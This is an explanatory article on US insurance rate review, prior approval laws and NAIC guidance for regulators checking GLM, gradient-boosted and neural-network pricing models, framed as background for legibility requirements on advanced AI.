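# Insurance rate review, simpler pricing models and legibility requirements for advanced AI

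## What are prior approval and an insurance pricing model?

In the United States, state governments regulate most insurance prices. An insurer that wants to change its car or home insurance prices usually has to send the state's insurance department a rate filing, a set of documents that supports the new prices and includes any statistical model behind them. In some states the insurer may charge the new prices as soon as it has filed, or even before. In others it has to wait until the regulator agrees, a rule called prior approval. State officials have therefore had years of practice examining companies' predictive models. Their experience may bear on proposals for legibility requirements in advanced AI, which are rules that a model, or its reasoning, must be in a form that an outside reviewer can understand and check.

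### The legal test and the filing laws

Reviewers apply a three-part standard. *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), guidance from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, says a reviewer should first ensure that rates are "not excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Broadly, a rate is excessive if it brings in far more than claims, expenses and a reasonable profit require. It is inadequate if it brings in so little that the insurer might fail to pay its claims. It is unfairly discriminatory if customers pay different prices for reasons unrelated to what they are likely to cost the insurer.

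Insurance pricing involves charging different people different prices, so the standard prohibits only unfair discrimination. Under the NAIC guidance, reviewers check that each characteristic in a model relates to real differences in expected losses or expenses, and that the insurer has not used a characteristic the state prohibits. A regulator can judge whether rates are excessive or inadequate largely from totals, by comparing the premiums an insurer expects to collect with the claims it expects to pay. But the pricing model produces the differences between customers, so a reviewer has to at least partly understand the model to judge whether those differences are unfair.

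States differ in when they apply the test. The table below groups the 50 states by their rules for personal car insurance as of 2025, based on the state-by-state listing in the NAIC's *2022/2023 Auto Insurance Database Report* (2025).

| Filing law | When an insurer may use a new rate | States |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the department approves it | 16, plus the District of Columbia |
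| File-and-use | After filing it, sometimes with a waiting period | 20 |
| Use-and-file | At once, with a filing due within a set period | 9 |
| Flex rating | Without approval if the change stays inside a percentage band | 4 |
| No file | At once, with records open to the regulator on request | 1 (Wyoming) |

Many prior approval laws contain a "deemer" provision, which lets the insurer use a rate if the department does not refuse it within a set number of days. Under file-and-use laws, the department can still disapprove a rate after the insurer starts using it. Flex rating, a compromise between the two systems, requires prior approval only for rate changes above a set percentage, which ranges from 7% in South Carolina to 25% in Kentucky.

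States don't always fit these labels neatly, and NAIC documents classify some of them differently. The NAIC report counts Florida as a prior approval state, while noting that the statute's own wording is "File and Use" and that companies may charge a new rate first if they accept the risk of having to refund any excess. It also counts Georgia, which requires approval only for the coverages that drivers must buy by law. A separate NAIC document from the same year, *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), classes six of the sixteen states (Connecticut, Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Mississippi and Nevada) and the District of Columbia as file-and-use. Both documents record a 90-day wait before an insurer may use a new car insurance rate in Michigan, but only the first classes the wait as prior approval.

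Comparing states that have prior approval with states that don't is the obvious way to study how it affects insurers' choice of model, but the result may depend on whose list of prior-approval states the researcher uses. The other states also regulate models. Vermont, for example, is a use-and-file state, and its regulator can still disapprove a rate that lacks supporting information. State laws also change, as when Louisiana moved from prior approval to file-and-use in May 2024.

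### New York's change in November 2026

New York has recently moved in the opposite direction. It required prior approval for personal car insurance rates from 2001 until January 1, 2009, when the legislature replaced it with flex rating to "enhance competition", according to the preamble to New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Flexible Rating For Nonbusiness Automobile Insurance Policies*. Under flex rating, an insurer could raise its overall average rate up to twice in 12 months without prior approval, provided the two increases together stayed within 5%. For example, it could raise the rate by 3% in the spring and another 1.5% in the autumn, and the department would learn of both increases from the insurer's filings.

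That ended on November 27, 2026. Any increase now needs approval first, Simpson (2026) reported in *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases*. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of the state's Department of Financial Services, defended the change as bringing "greater transparency and oversight". Insurers' trade groups had backed most of the wider car insurance reforms but questioned this one, arguing that flexibility keeps the market competitive and financially stable. Filings submitted before November 27 stay under the old rules. According to Levin, Emmanuel, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *New York Department of Financial Services Informs Insurers*, the legislature has also set the flex-rating statute to expire on May 27, 2030. From then on, every personal car insurance rate filing will need approval, whether it raises or lowers rates.

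(None of this alters the count in the table. The NAIC already listed New York as a prior approval state, with a 5% flex band in the notes.)

A price increase triggers the approval requirement, whatever kind of model produced it. Insurers often replace a pricing model without changing the average price, so some customers pay more and others pay less. According to *New York tightened its car insurance rules* (2026), by the staff of the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, insurers may still file some changes of this sort without advance approval, but not if the change raises the annual premium on an individual policy. If the average stays the same and one customer's premium falls, another's must rise. If that account of the rule is right, almost any new model that changes relative prices among existing customers will need approval.

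The same reforms restrict what goes into a model. Insurance Journal's *New York Proposes Rule to Require Prior Approval* (2026) lists homeownership, occupation, education level and zip code among the characteristics on which car insurers may no longer base rates. Such a ban applies equally to simple and complicated models. The approval rule is only days old, so nobody can have measured its effect on prices or models yet.

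### From claims to a price

A pricing model predicts what a customer will cost the insurer in claims. Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, usually split that cost in two. Claim frequency is the number of claims per insured car per year. Claim severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplying them gives the expected claim cost, or "pure premium":

expected claim cost = claim frequency × claim severity

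Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cars for a year, receives 50 claims and pays out $400,000. Frequency is 0.05 claims per car, severity is $8,000 per claim, and the expected claim cost is $400 per car. A pricing model replaces this single average with a figure for each kind of customer.

The usual tool is the generalized linear model (GLM). The NAIC guidance put it behind most of the predictive models in personal car and home insurance in 2020. A GLM has three parts: an assumption about how the outcome varies at random, a weighted sum of the customer's characteristics, and a "link" that connects the sum to the prediction. In pricing the link is normally a logarithm, which gives

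ln(E[Y]) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here E[Y] is the expected value of whatever the model predicts, such as claim cost. Each x is a characteristic, which can be a number (the age of the car) or a switch that takes the value 1 if the customer has the characteristic and 0 if not. The βs are coefficients that the software estimates from past claims. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

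E[Y] = e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂) × … × e^(βₚxₚ)

The first term is a base amount and every other term is a multiplier. A coefficient of 0.336 on "driver under 25" becomes a factor of about 1.4, so young drivers cost about 40% more than otherwise identical older ones. An insurer that models claim frequency and severity separately can multiply the two factors. If young drivers have 1.25 times as many claims and each claim costs 1.12 times as much, the combined factor is 1.4.

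A person can work out the resulting tariff on paper. For example, an insurer might start with a base premium of $600, which already includes its expenses and profit, and apply three factors to a customer: 1.4 for being under 25, 0.9 for driving few miles, and 1.1 for the type of car.

$600 × 1.4 = $840.00
$840.00 × 0.9 = $756.00
$756.00 × 1.1 = $831.60

Anyone who disputes the $831.60 can point to the number they object to. The factor of 1.4 is listed on one line of the filing and applies to every driver under 25, regardless of what or how far they drive. It may differ from the model's estimate, because insurers often adjust the estimates by judgment before filing them.

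GLMs are not always this clean, however. Kuo and Lupton (2020), in *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing*, give the example of a GLM for claim severity that includes driver age, vehicle age, the square of vehicle age, sex, and two "interactions", which are products of characteristics: driver age times vehicle age, and driver age times sex. In that model an extra year on the driver's age multiplies the prediction by

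e^(β₁ + β₄ × vehicle age + β₆ × male)

so the effect of age depends on the car and on the driver's sex. An insurer can still lay out one such interaction as a small grid of factors. With dozens of them, the reader is back in the dark, although the model is still formally a GLM.

How legible a model is depends partly on what its reader has learned. GLMs were once new and opaque themselves. Actuaries used to set factors by looking at one characteristic at a time, which double-counts effects when characteristics overlap (for example, young drivers may also tend to own older cars). GLMs correct for the overlap, but the NAIC guidance describes them as harder to interpret than the methods they replaced and warns that it may take "more than a casual introduction to statistics" to understand how one works.

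### Boosted trees and neural networks

A gradient boosting machine (GBM) consists of decision trees. A decision tree is a short sequence of if-else questions that ends in a number. For example, a tree might predict a particular amount if the driver is under 25 and the car is less than five years old. One small tree predicts poorly. To build a GBM, the software starts with the same prediction for everybody, measures how far off it is for each past customer, and fits a small tree to those errors. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, then repeats these steps on the remaining errors for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The final prediction is the starting value plus all the scaled corrections.

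An invented example with only two trees is enough to show what happens to the factors. Everyone starts at $600. The first tree adds $300 for a driver under 25 with a new car and $150 for a driver under 25 with an old car, and takes off $40 for anyone older. The second tree looks only at new cars, adding $90 if the annual mileage is high and taking off $20 if it is low. These are the predictions for low-mileage customers:

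| | New car | Old car |
|---|---|---|
| Driver under 25 | $880 | $750 |
| Driver 25 or over | $540 | $560 |

Being under 25 multiplies the price by 1.63 for someone with a new car and by 1.34 for someone with an old one. No single "young driver" factor exists for the insurer to file. Here a two-by-two table would do instead, but with a thousand trees and thirty characteristics the effect of age can depend on nearly everything else about the customer, and a complete table would have more cells than the insurer has policyholders. (Pricing GBMs often add their corrections on a logarithmic scale, so that the trees multiply. The dependence remains.)

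A neural network instead passes the customer's characteristics through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with those outputs, and the last layer produces the predicted cost. Because of the nonlinear step, a characteristic no longer has a fixed factor. For example, a unit might add 1 if the driver is under 25, add 1 if the car is high-powered, subtract 1, and replace negative results with zero. It outputs 1 for a young driver in a high-powered car and 0 otherwise. The weights in this unit are visible, but none of them is "the effect of being young", because that effect depends on the car. A working network has many such units, and later layers combine their outputs again.

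People often call these models black boxes, which suggests that something is hidden. Kuo and Lupton object to the term, rightly, I think, because the equations are public, the arithmetic is usually deterministic, and an insurer could print every weight and every tree in its filing. But a reviewer could use that printout to recompute any customer's price exactly and still not understand why the model produced it.

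### Reading, explaining and testing

A reviewer who asks for a "legible" model could be making any of at least three demands, and a model can meet one while failing another.

The most demanding approach is to read the whole model. The NAIC guidance comes close to this when it tells reviewers to examine "all aspects of the model", from its assumptions and variables to any smaller models that feed into it. A reviewer can do this with a modest GLM by going down the list of factors and stopping at any that look odd. For a GBM or a neural network, the reviewer has to rely on summaries, which analysts produce by feeding the model altered data and watching the output. One method shuffles the values of a single characteristic among all customers and measures how much accuracy the model loses. When Kuo and Lupton did this to a neural network they had trained to predict car insurance losses, the make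 of the car mattered most and the driver's sex least. Another method, the partial dependence plot, sets one characteristic to the same value for every customer, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In their network, the average predicted loss fell as cars aged, up to about 18 years, and then appeared to rise, but there were too few cars that old for the rise to mean much.

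Such summaries are useful but leave things out. In the two-tree example, being under 25 adds $340 for customers with new cars and $190 for those with old ones. If the insurer has equal numbers of each, the plot will show that being under 25 adds $265, which is wrong for both groups. The averaging can also include customers who could not exist, such as someone who owns a 20-year-old car of a model launched last year.

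Explaining one customer's price is a narrower task. Under the NAIC guidance, reviewers consider how an insurer would explain a premium change to the customer. Kuo and Lupton point out that people tend to ask for a comparison, such as why they pay more than a colleague who drives a similar car. Under the GLM tariff, the answer is direct, because a colleague over 25 with the same car and mileage pays $594 and the factor of 1.4 accounts for the entire difference.

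For a GBM or a network, software can divide a prediction into contributions from each characteristic, but the result depends on the order in which the characteristics are changed. For example, the young driver with a new car pays $880, and an older driver with an old car pays $560. If the analyst changes the age first, youth accounts for $190 of the $320 gap and the car for $130. If the analyst changes the car first, youth accounts for $340 and the car takes off $20. Both divisions are arithmetically correct, but they would give the customer opposite ideas about whether the new car was a mistake. A popular remedy, Shapley values, averages over every possible order, which here gives $265 for youth and $55 for the car. This makes the answer consistent, but whether it is a good explanation is more doubtful, because it doesn't correspond to any change the customer could make.

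A model's results can be tested without looking inside it. The reviewer, or the insurer under instruction, runs the model on policies not used to build it and compares the predictions with the claims that followed, both overall and for particular groups. The NAIC guidance calls for this kind of validation evidence for the whole rating plan as well as the statistical model. A GBM can pass such a test even when a more readable GLM fails it. However, testing covers only the comparisons somebody thought to make, on the customers in the data, so it can miss an unexpected problem that a person might notice when reading a list of factors.

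The demand to read the whole model is the only one of these that limits what kind of model an insurer can build. To avoid that limit, Kuo and Lupton propose that actuaries, regulators and representatives of the public agree on a list of questions, and that a model count as interpretable if the explanations that come with it can answer them. A neural network could qualify under that definition, but the reviewer would understand only as much about it as the questions cover.

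## What must an insurer show before a pricing model is approved?

Suppose an insurer wants to replace the GLM behind its car insurance prices with a GBM of 1,000 trees, in a state with prior approval. The NAIC's guidance doesn't forbid this. The insurer has to convince the state's reviewer that the new prices pass the same three-part test as the old ones, and most of the work is preparing the evidence it sends with the filing.

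Since 2020 the NAIC has published a series of nonbinding documents on what evidence insurers should provide for a pricing model. The first, the 2020 white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, expressly leaves the legal standards unchanged. But according to the NAIC, many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own, so the guidance probably has more influence in practice than its formal status suggests.

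### Four levels of information

The NAIC's Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Task Force, a group of state regulators, adopted the white paper in September 2020, and the NAIC's full membership adopted it in April 2021. The task force focused it on GLMs for personal car and home insurance because reviewers knew those filings best. An appendix lists 79 items for reviewing a GLM and ranks each by how early the reviewer is likely to need it. The examples below come from the August 2020 text.

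| Level | When the reviewer needs the information | Example for a GLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | A definition of every variable |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the most basic models | The spread of premium changes among existing customers |
| 3 | If the first two levels leave concerns unresolved | A reason why each variable should raise or lower claims |
| 4 | If serious concerns remain after that | The variables that the insurer considered and rejected |

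The regulators' task force estimated that an insurer would already have more than half of this information in its records, that about a quarter would take a little analysis, and that another quarter would take more. Nobody seems to have measured how long the work takes an insurer.

The task force later added appendices for tree-based models (2022), generalized additive models (2023) and regularized GLMs (2024). They use the same four levels, but the tree appendix moves several items up. The explanation of why each variable should matter moves from Level 3 to Level 1 and now comes with a plot of the variable's effect. Sample records, with the model's prediction for each, move from Level 4 to Level 2. For a GLM, 12 of the 36 items about building the model are at Level 1, compared with 17 of 38 for a tree-based model. The total amount of information is similar, but an insurer with a tree-based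 model has to provide more of it at the start.

Reviewers of a GLM check at Level 1 whether the same variable enters the prices twice, for instance once directly and once through a credit score. For tree models this check drops to Level 3, because each split uses only one variable and overlapping variables do less harm.

### From submission to decision

Some state insurance departments then review the model themselves, while others ask the NAIC's modelling staff for help. The draft *NAIC Model Review Manual* (NAIC, 2025), circulated in June 2025, describes the second route. After comments from insurers and states, the NAIC's Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Task Force adopted a revised manual on November 4, 2025, with one abstention, according to the minutes in *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (NAIC, 2025). The time limits and quotas given here come from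 the June draft.

The insurer with the 1,000-tree GBM submits its filing through SERFF, an electronic system that most states use. The state's reviewer first collects the supporting documents and searches a shared database for an earlier review of the same model. If there is none, the reviewer can request a free report from the NAIC. NAIC staff reply within two business days with a completion date, and the reviewer accepts it or withdraws the request.

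The NAIC's report goes to the state, and the insurer never sees it. The state's reviewer decides which of the report's questions to send the insurer as objections. For a GBM, these might include why the insurer kept a variable that barely affects the predictions, or how it chose 1,000 trees. NAIC staff schedule two more rounds to review the insurer's answers, and aim to finish each round within 30 days of receiving them. If important questions remain after the second round, the state arranges a call with the insurer.

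The state then decides, and the insurer often amends its filing as a result. At the November 2025 meeting, Michael McKenney of the Pennsylvania Insurance Department described a filing in which the insurer proposed a rate for customers whose location it did not know that was more than 1,000% higher than the rate for a known location. The department had to raise the matter three times before the insurer removed the charge and the department could approve the filing.

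Under the NAIC's draft manual, NAIC staff do not write objections or recommend that a state accept or reject a model or any of its variables. They also do not run a separate analysis of whether a model's variables correlate with unlawful characteristics, or whether its prices fall more heavily on a protected group. A state that suspects a GBM has reconstructed a banned characteristic from permitted ones has to investigate this itself.

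The reports are confidential, and the NAIC does not publish a list of the states that use the service. Allstate, a large car and home insurer, asked in its comments to see the reports on its own filings, arguing that the feedback would help it improve later ones. It also wanted to know when NAIC staff were reviewing a filing and which states took part. The white paper had described review as a process in which insurers learn from the questions and teach the reviewers. Insurers see the objections but not the expert analysis behind them.

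### How the NAIC rations reviews

The NAIC has few modelling staff, so the draft manual limits who can get a report. Staff concentrate on the 20 largest insurance groups and on outside vendors that operate in at least ten states, with exceptions for new products and for smaller companies that try something innovative. A state can ask for initial reviews of two models a month. States that asked for fewer reviews in the previous six months get priority, and staff reserve at least four places a month for states whose law gives them little time to respond, often 30 days.

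The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), whose members write about two-thirds of US property and casualty insurance, objected to the focus on size. It argued that large insurers can hire skilled modellers, so the badly built models may be elsewhere. It suggested that the NAIC also look at customer complaints or at how well a company governs its models. APCIA seems right about where errors are likely, but the NAIC's stated aim was to put effort where it has the greatest impact, and a mistake at a top-20 insurer affects far more customers.

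The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), which has nearly 1,500 members, complained instead that its members generally found NAIC reviews slower than the states' own, despite the 30-day commitment, but it gave no figures.

### The GLM and tree checklists

The manual comes with checklists of the documents an insurer should supply. NAIC staff want the "essential" information before they write a full initial report. Other information is "sometimes needed", usually because something about the model looks unusual. Under the checklists, an update to a previously filed model counts as a refresh if it keeps the same data sources, variables and type of model. Switching from a GLM to a GBM always counts as a new model.

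Much of the essential information is the same for both types. The insurer describes its data and any known errors, promises to keep the modelling data for at least seven years, and explains why each variable would plausibly affect claims. It also shows how many existing customers' premiums would change, and by how much. The table compares the items that describe the model itself, as listed in the revised checklists that the NAIC attached to the November minutes.

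| What the reviewer wants to know | GLM | Tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| How did the insurer set up the model? | The equation, the assumed distribution of errors, the link function and any weights | The same where they apply, plus the number and depth of the trees, the learning rate, the sampling, the minimum data in each branch, and how the insurer chose these settings |
| Does each variable belong in the model? | A demonstration of statistical significance by at least one of five methods | A chart that ranks the variables by importance, with reasons for keeping the weakest |
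| What does each variable do? | A coefficient for every level of every variable | At least one plot for each variable, with comments on why the pattern is reasonable |
| Do the predictions hold up on new data? | Predicted and actual results for groups of customers, in the state and countrywide | The same, plus a plot of the error falling with each added tree |
| How does the model become a price? | The current, indicated and proposed factor for each class of customer | A diagram of the first tree, and any departures from indicated factors if the insurer uses factors |
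| Can the reviewer reproduce a price? | Ten worked examples | Ten worked examples and, if needed, documentation of every tree |

The third row matters most for legibility. A GLM's coefficients are the model, so the reviewer can see the whole model in one spreadsheet. The plots for a GBM only summarize the model, and they have the weaknesses described earlier.

The diagram of the first tree is of limited use because it shows how only one tree sorts customers, and the other 999 trees also affect the price. The first tree in a GBM captures the broadest pattern and may well look sensible. *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, by three of the NAIC's modelling staff (Kloese, Yu and Perez, 2024), points out that later trees correct the remaining errors and can look counterintuitive individually.

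Interactions are a bigger gap. In a GLM, the modeller usually adds each interaction deliberately, and the white paper advises reviewers to focus on why the insurer included them. A GBM forms interactions automatically, possibly thousands of them, and they are a large part of what an insurer gains by moving from a GLM. The 2022 appendix repeats the white paper's request for the rationale behind any interaction, but the tree checklist has no item for it, so examining interactions depends almost entirely on the reviewer's initiative.

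Reviewers can at least confirm that the documents describe the model the insurer uses. Kloese and colleagues showed how to do this with a table that lists each decision tree's prediction and the final result for a sample of drivers. If the trees predict $50, $40 and $30 for a 16-year-old driver and the model averages them, the final result should be $40. Kloese and colleagues added that auditing every customer's predictions this way would still be extremely difficult.

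Reviewers also have rules of thumb. In a GLM, they question a variable with a p-value above 5%, meaning that an effect at least this large would appear more than 5% of the time even if the variable had no real effect. In a GBM, they consider trees eight or more splits deep extremely complex and expect a learning rate (the fraction of each tree's correction that the model adds) of 0.2 or less. Under the tree appendix, the model with fewer trees is preferable if two models reduce the error by about the same amount. These conventions encourage insurers to build simpler GBMs but don't prohibit GBMs.

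### Models between a GLM and a GBM, and neural networks

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a GLM in which some characteristics enter through a smooth curve instead of a single coefficient:

g(E[Y]) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + f₁(x₂) + f₂(x₃) + …

Here g is the link function and each f is a curve that the software fits to the data. For example, the curve for driver age might fall steeply until 25, flatten out, and rise again after 70. The software penalizes curves that wiggle too much, and a setting called λ controls how strongly. A reviewer can judge whether the curve's shape makes sense, which Kloese and colleagues treat as a Level 1 question. They treat the formulas behind it as only Level 4, because different formulas often produce nearly the same shape. GAMs are therefore still fairly legible, although the reader looks at a graph instead of a list of factors.

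The 2024 appendix covers penalized regression models, which it calls regularized GLMs. These models keep the form of a GLM but pull coefficients toward zero, or toward another starting value, unless the data strongly support something else. This makes them less likely to fit noise in the data. The finished model is as readable as an ordinary GLM, but many of the programs that fit it produce no p-values, so reviewers need another way to check the variables. The insurer can refit the model on many random samples of its data to see whether the coefficients stay roughly the same, or build an ordinary GLM with the same variables and report its p-values.

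NAIC staff suggest extending the second method by having the insurer explain, once it has a similar GLM, why it prefers the other model. The 2024 appendix includes this as a Level 1 item for regularized GLMs, where reviewers are to understand why the model is preferable to a standard GLM. The corresponding item for tree-based models is only to understand why that type of model is appropriate for its role. The standard GLM is therefore an explicit benchmark for regularized GLMs, but not for GBMs.

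The neural network checklist seems to be written for classifying images, such as judging the condition of a roof from an aerial photograph. Insurers report how often the network puts an image in the wrong category, and supply heat maps of the parts of the image that drove the worst scores. They also state whether a person could reach the same result with an objective list of criteria, whether anyone has compared the predictions with real roof inspections, and how a customer can appeal. These questions are sensible for roofs, but a network that predicts claim costs in dollars does not sort anything into categories. The APCIA complained that the draft treated neural networks and classification as the same thing. The revised version still includes the table of right and wrong categories as essential information. It adds plots of each variable's contribution for networks that work from ordinary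 data, but unlike the other checklists, it has no item for a reason behind each variable.

### Three exchanges over complex models

Filings from 2019 to 2021 show how reviewers dealt with such models before most of this guidance existed. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Machine learning methods getting approval in P&C rate filings* (2022) searched these filings for machine learning terms and found a few insurers that had used the methods and won approval. It describes what the regulators wanted in three cases.

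GEICO, one of the largest US car insurers, filed a random forest of 800 decision trees in Illinois. A random forest grows each tree independently on a random sample of the data and averages the trees' predictions. The Illinois regulators asked whether GEICO could fit a GLM to the forest's predictions instead of providing all 800 trees. Such a GLM would be a surrogate model, a simpler model that reproduces the predictions of a complex one.

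In Nevada, regulators asked American Family for the importance of each variable in its random forest. In Montana, regulators asked XL Specialty for plots of Shapley values and pointed out that a popular software package already had a function to calculate them.

The Nevada and Montana requests added a summary without changing the model. The Illinois request could have larger consequences. If the GLM matches the forest closely, the insurer may as well charge the GLM's prices, which everyone can read. If it doesn't, the reviewer has a clear account of prices that differ from what some customers are charged. For example, the reviewer might be able to trace every dollar of a $780 GLM price while the customer pays the forest's price of $900. S&P did not report how GEICO answered.

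The three exchanges show that regulators in at least three states were willing to approve models they could not read in full, at a time when the NAIC's written guidance covered only GLMs. Three exchanges are too few to show what reviewers usually do, and an insurer that avoided random forests because it expected objections would have left no filing for S&P to find.

### What the insurers objected to

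The APCIA's most technical objection concerned factor tables. The draft tree checklist included a spreadsheet carried over from GLMs, with columns for each factor's current value, the value the model indicates and the value the insurer proposes. The association replied that filling in these columns for a GBM would be "practical but meaningless". It argued that no tree in the new model corresponds to a particular tree in the old one, so there would be no current values to enter. Insurers also don't adjust individual trees by judgment, as they do GLM factors, so the indicated and proposed values would always be equal.

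It also objected to a table listing the prediction for every possible combination of characteristics. With 15 characteristics of five levels each, the table would need 5¹⁵ rows, or about 30.5 billion. A GLM without interactions has just as many combinations, but the table is unnecessary because a base price and 75 factors are enough to calculate every prediction.

The regulators seem to have accepted most of the first point. Under the revised checklist, insurers report departures from indicated factors only "if applicable", such as when an insurer uses a tree-based model to sort customers into tiers and then sets a factor for each tier. The table of combinations is still allowed, but only as one of three ways to document the whole model, along with diagrams of every tree or a complete set of splitting rules. Insurers supply this documentation only if a reviewer needs it, and its stated purpose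 is to allow future audits. That purpose is reasonable even if no person reads the rules, because software can use them to recompute any customer's price.

An insurer could use 1,000 decision trees to score each customer, divide the scores into 20 tiers, and file a table of 20 factors. Anyone could read the table, but they couldn't tell from it why a particular customer was placed in tier 14.

The trade group NAMIC objected to making insurers explain why each variable should affect claims. It argued that insurers choose variables because they correlate with losses, and that a "rational explanation" is open to interpretation and would bring subjective bias into a statistical process. One NAIC reviewer wrote "I disagree" in the margin of the revised checklists and added that the regulators wanted the explanation because of the white paper. Four colleagues agreed, and the item stayed in the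 checklists.

The white paper and the NAIC's staff give the reasons, which the margin notes leave out. An insurer that tests 1,000 variables will find some that fit past claims by luck. Kloese and colleagues demonstrated this by adding 100 columns of random numbers to a data set and fitting a GLM. Seven of the columns had p-values below 5%, close to the five expected by chance. They then built a model that included the two most "significant" columns, and a chart comparing its predictions with actual results still looked respectable. An overall accuracy test can therefore miss a worthless variable, which a person would catch by asking why a random number should affect car accidents.

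According to the white paper, proving that a variable causes claims is neither practical nor expected. A missing explanation leads to more scrutiny but not automatic rejection. NAMIC still has a point, because people are good at inventing reasons. If older cars had more claims, an insurer could cite worn brakes, and if they had fewer, it could say their owners drive less. The requirement to explain a variable probably works best against variables that nobody can plausibly link to claims, such as the white paper's example of murder statistics in a model of wind damage. It is much weaker against a plausible variable whose effect is spurious.

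The associations also called the checklists too prescriptive, and the regulators made several concessions. The APCIA had objected to relying on p-values and confidence intervals, and insurers can now show a GLM variable's significance through any of five methods. They give the credentials of the lead modeller and the reviewing actuary instead of the whole team's. The regulators also appear to have cut the sample of modelling records from 100 to 10, and the minimum number of groups in the accuracy charts from 20 to 10. These changes reduce the paperwork, but none of them makes a complex model harder or easier to approve than a simple one.

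### Florida's hurricane models

Florida takes another approach to hurricane models. Severe storms are too rare for an insurer to price hurricane damage from its own recent claims, so it uses a catastrophe model. This is a computer program that simulates many thousands of storms, estimates the wind at each property, and converts the wind into damage and the damage into claims. Such a model is far more complicated than a GLM, and no reviewer could check it by going down a list of factors.

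In 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, the state legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, a panel of experts that evaluates hurricane loss models. Section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes, which established the commission, makes it state policy to encourage the most sophisticated actuarial methods. A modelling company submits its model under the commission's published standards, which cover meteorology, statistics, the vulnerability of buildings, actuarial methods and software. A team of specialists in those fields then visits the company to examine the model, including material the company keeps secret from competitors. If the commission votes to accept the model, insurers can use it to support their rate filings.

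Some of the standards test the model's behaviour directly. For example, expected losses must not rise when a building is stronger or the policyholder's deductible is higher, with everything else equal. The specialists can run such a test even on a complex model, provided they have access to it and a firm idea of what it should do.

This works partly because only a handful of companies build hurricane models and many insurers use each one, so one long audit covers many insurers. The specialists can also use physics and engineering to judge how a model should behave, without relying on the insurer's data. Car insurers, by contrast, each build their own GBM and may replace it every year or two, and physics and engineering can't predict how much a driver's credit history should matter. A state could still use the same behavioural tests. A reviewer could run the 1,000-tree GBM on pairs of customers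 who differ only in their accident record, and check that the driver with more accidents never pays less.

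## Did rate review cause insurers to choose simpler models?

Rate review probably caused insurers to choose simpler models to some extent, but nobody has measured how much. The NAIC's guidance permits GBMs, so any effect has to come from what insurers expect to happen after they file. An insurer that expects a GBM to draw too many objections may file a GLM instead, or never build the GBM. Kuo and Lupton noted that in many states a filing with a new or sophisticated model may attract particular scrutiny, which would give insurers a reason to expect objections.

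Any form of rate review might push insurers toward simpler models, because the insurance department may ask how a model works. Prior approval might have an additional effect, because the insurer has to answer before it can charge the new prices. But departments in file-and-use states ask questions too. If they ask much the same ones, a comparison between prior approval and file-and-use states will show little difference, even if review as a whole has a large effect.

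### The NAIC surveys

Most of the numbers come from surveys that state regulators ran through the NAIC. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) compiled the results in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*. In 2021, nine states surveyed insurers with more than $75 million in car insurance premiums, and 193 took part. In 2023, ten states surveyed home insurers with at least $50 million in premiums, and 194 took part.

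The headline figures of 88% of the car insurers and 70% of the home insurers having some AI include those that only had a system "under construction", which could mean a research project or a prototype. John Hilton (2023), in *NAIC: 70% of homeowner insurers are using AI, or are interested*, gave lower figures for home insurers, which he described as actual use. The table includes both sets of figures.

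| Business function | Car insurers, 2021 (using or developing) | Home insurers, 2023 (using or developing) | Home insurers, 2023 (using) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| Fraud detection | 58% | 55% | 42% |
| Marketing | 53% | 53% | 47% |
| Rating (setting prices) | 40% | 46% | 35% |
| Underwriting (deciding whom to insure) | 31% | 62% | 47% |
| Loss prevention | 8% | 18% | 14% |

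If Hilton's figures are right, about a quarter of the home insurers in the rating row had no AI in use yet. The car insurers' 80% for claims also combines 135 insurers that had AI in use with 20 that were still building it, according to Hilton's earlier article on the car survey.

Kevin Gaffney, Vermont's insurance commissioner and vice chairman of the NAIC working group on AI, attributed the lower use of advanced AI in rating and underwriting to state insurance departments' transparency requirements, according to Hilton's paraphrase. Vermont doesn't require prior approval for car insurance, so his explanation supports the broader claim about review more than the narrower one about prior approval.

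### How well the explanation fits

At first sight the car insurers' figures fit well, since AI was half as common in rating as in claims. The other rows fit less well. Car insurers used AI even less in underwriting than in rating, although states generally examine underwriting less closely than prices. Among home insurers, underwriting was the most common use of all once prototypes are included. Transparency requirements can't easily account for 31% in one survey and 62% in the other, especially as many of the same companies sell both products. Cole and colleagues note that seven of the ten largest home insurers in 2024 were also among the ten largest car insurers. And the least common use in both surveys was loss prevention, which rate reviewers have no reason to examine. (Gaffney may have meant something narrower by "advanced" AI than the surveys did, in which case these figures don't test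 his explanation at all.)

The functions also involve different work. Claims departments use AI to assess photographs of damage, which a GLM can't do, and to assign claims to staff and give adjusters information. Insurers price policies mostly from tables of numbers and categories, which a GLM already handles reasonably well. So AI would probably be more common in claims than in pricing even if states had never reviewed prices. Similarly, "underwriting" in the home survey includes processing renewals and checking applications for accuracy, which have little to do with predicting losses.

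An insurer can use "AI in rating" and still have a legible pricing model. The car survey's definition of AI covered neural networks, image recognition, some chatbots and any system that automatically selects which data to rely on. A regularized GLM that selects its own variables might qualify, although a reviewer can read all of its coefficients. A program that groups zip codes before an actuary fits an ordinary GLM might also qualify. The 40% could therefore include many insurers whose filed pricing models were legible.

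Insurers mostly gave mundane reasons for avoiding AI. Car, life and health insurers commonly cited the lack of a compelling business reason and a lack of resources and expertise. Every group except car insurers gave reliance on old computer systems as a top reason. Home insurers also said they were waiting for regulatory guidance, which gives Gaffney some support, although they may simply have wanted to know the rules before spending money.

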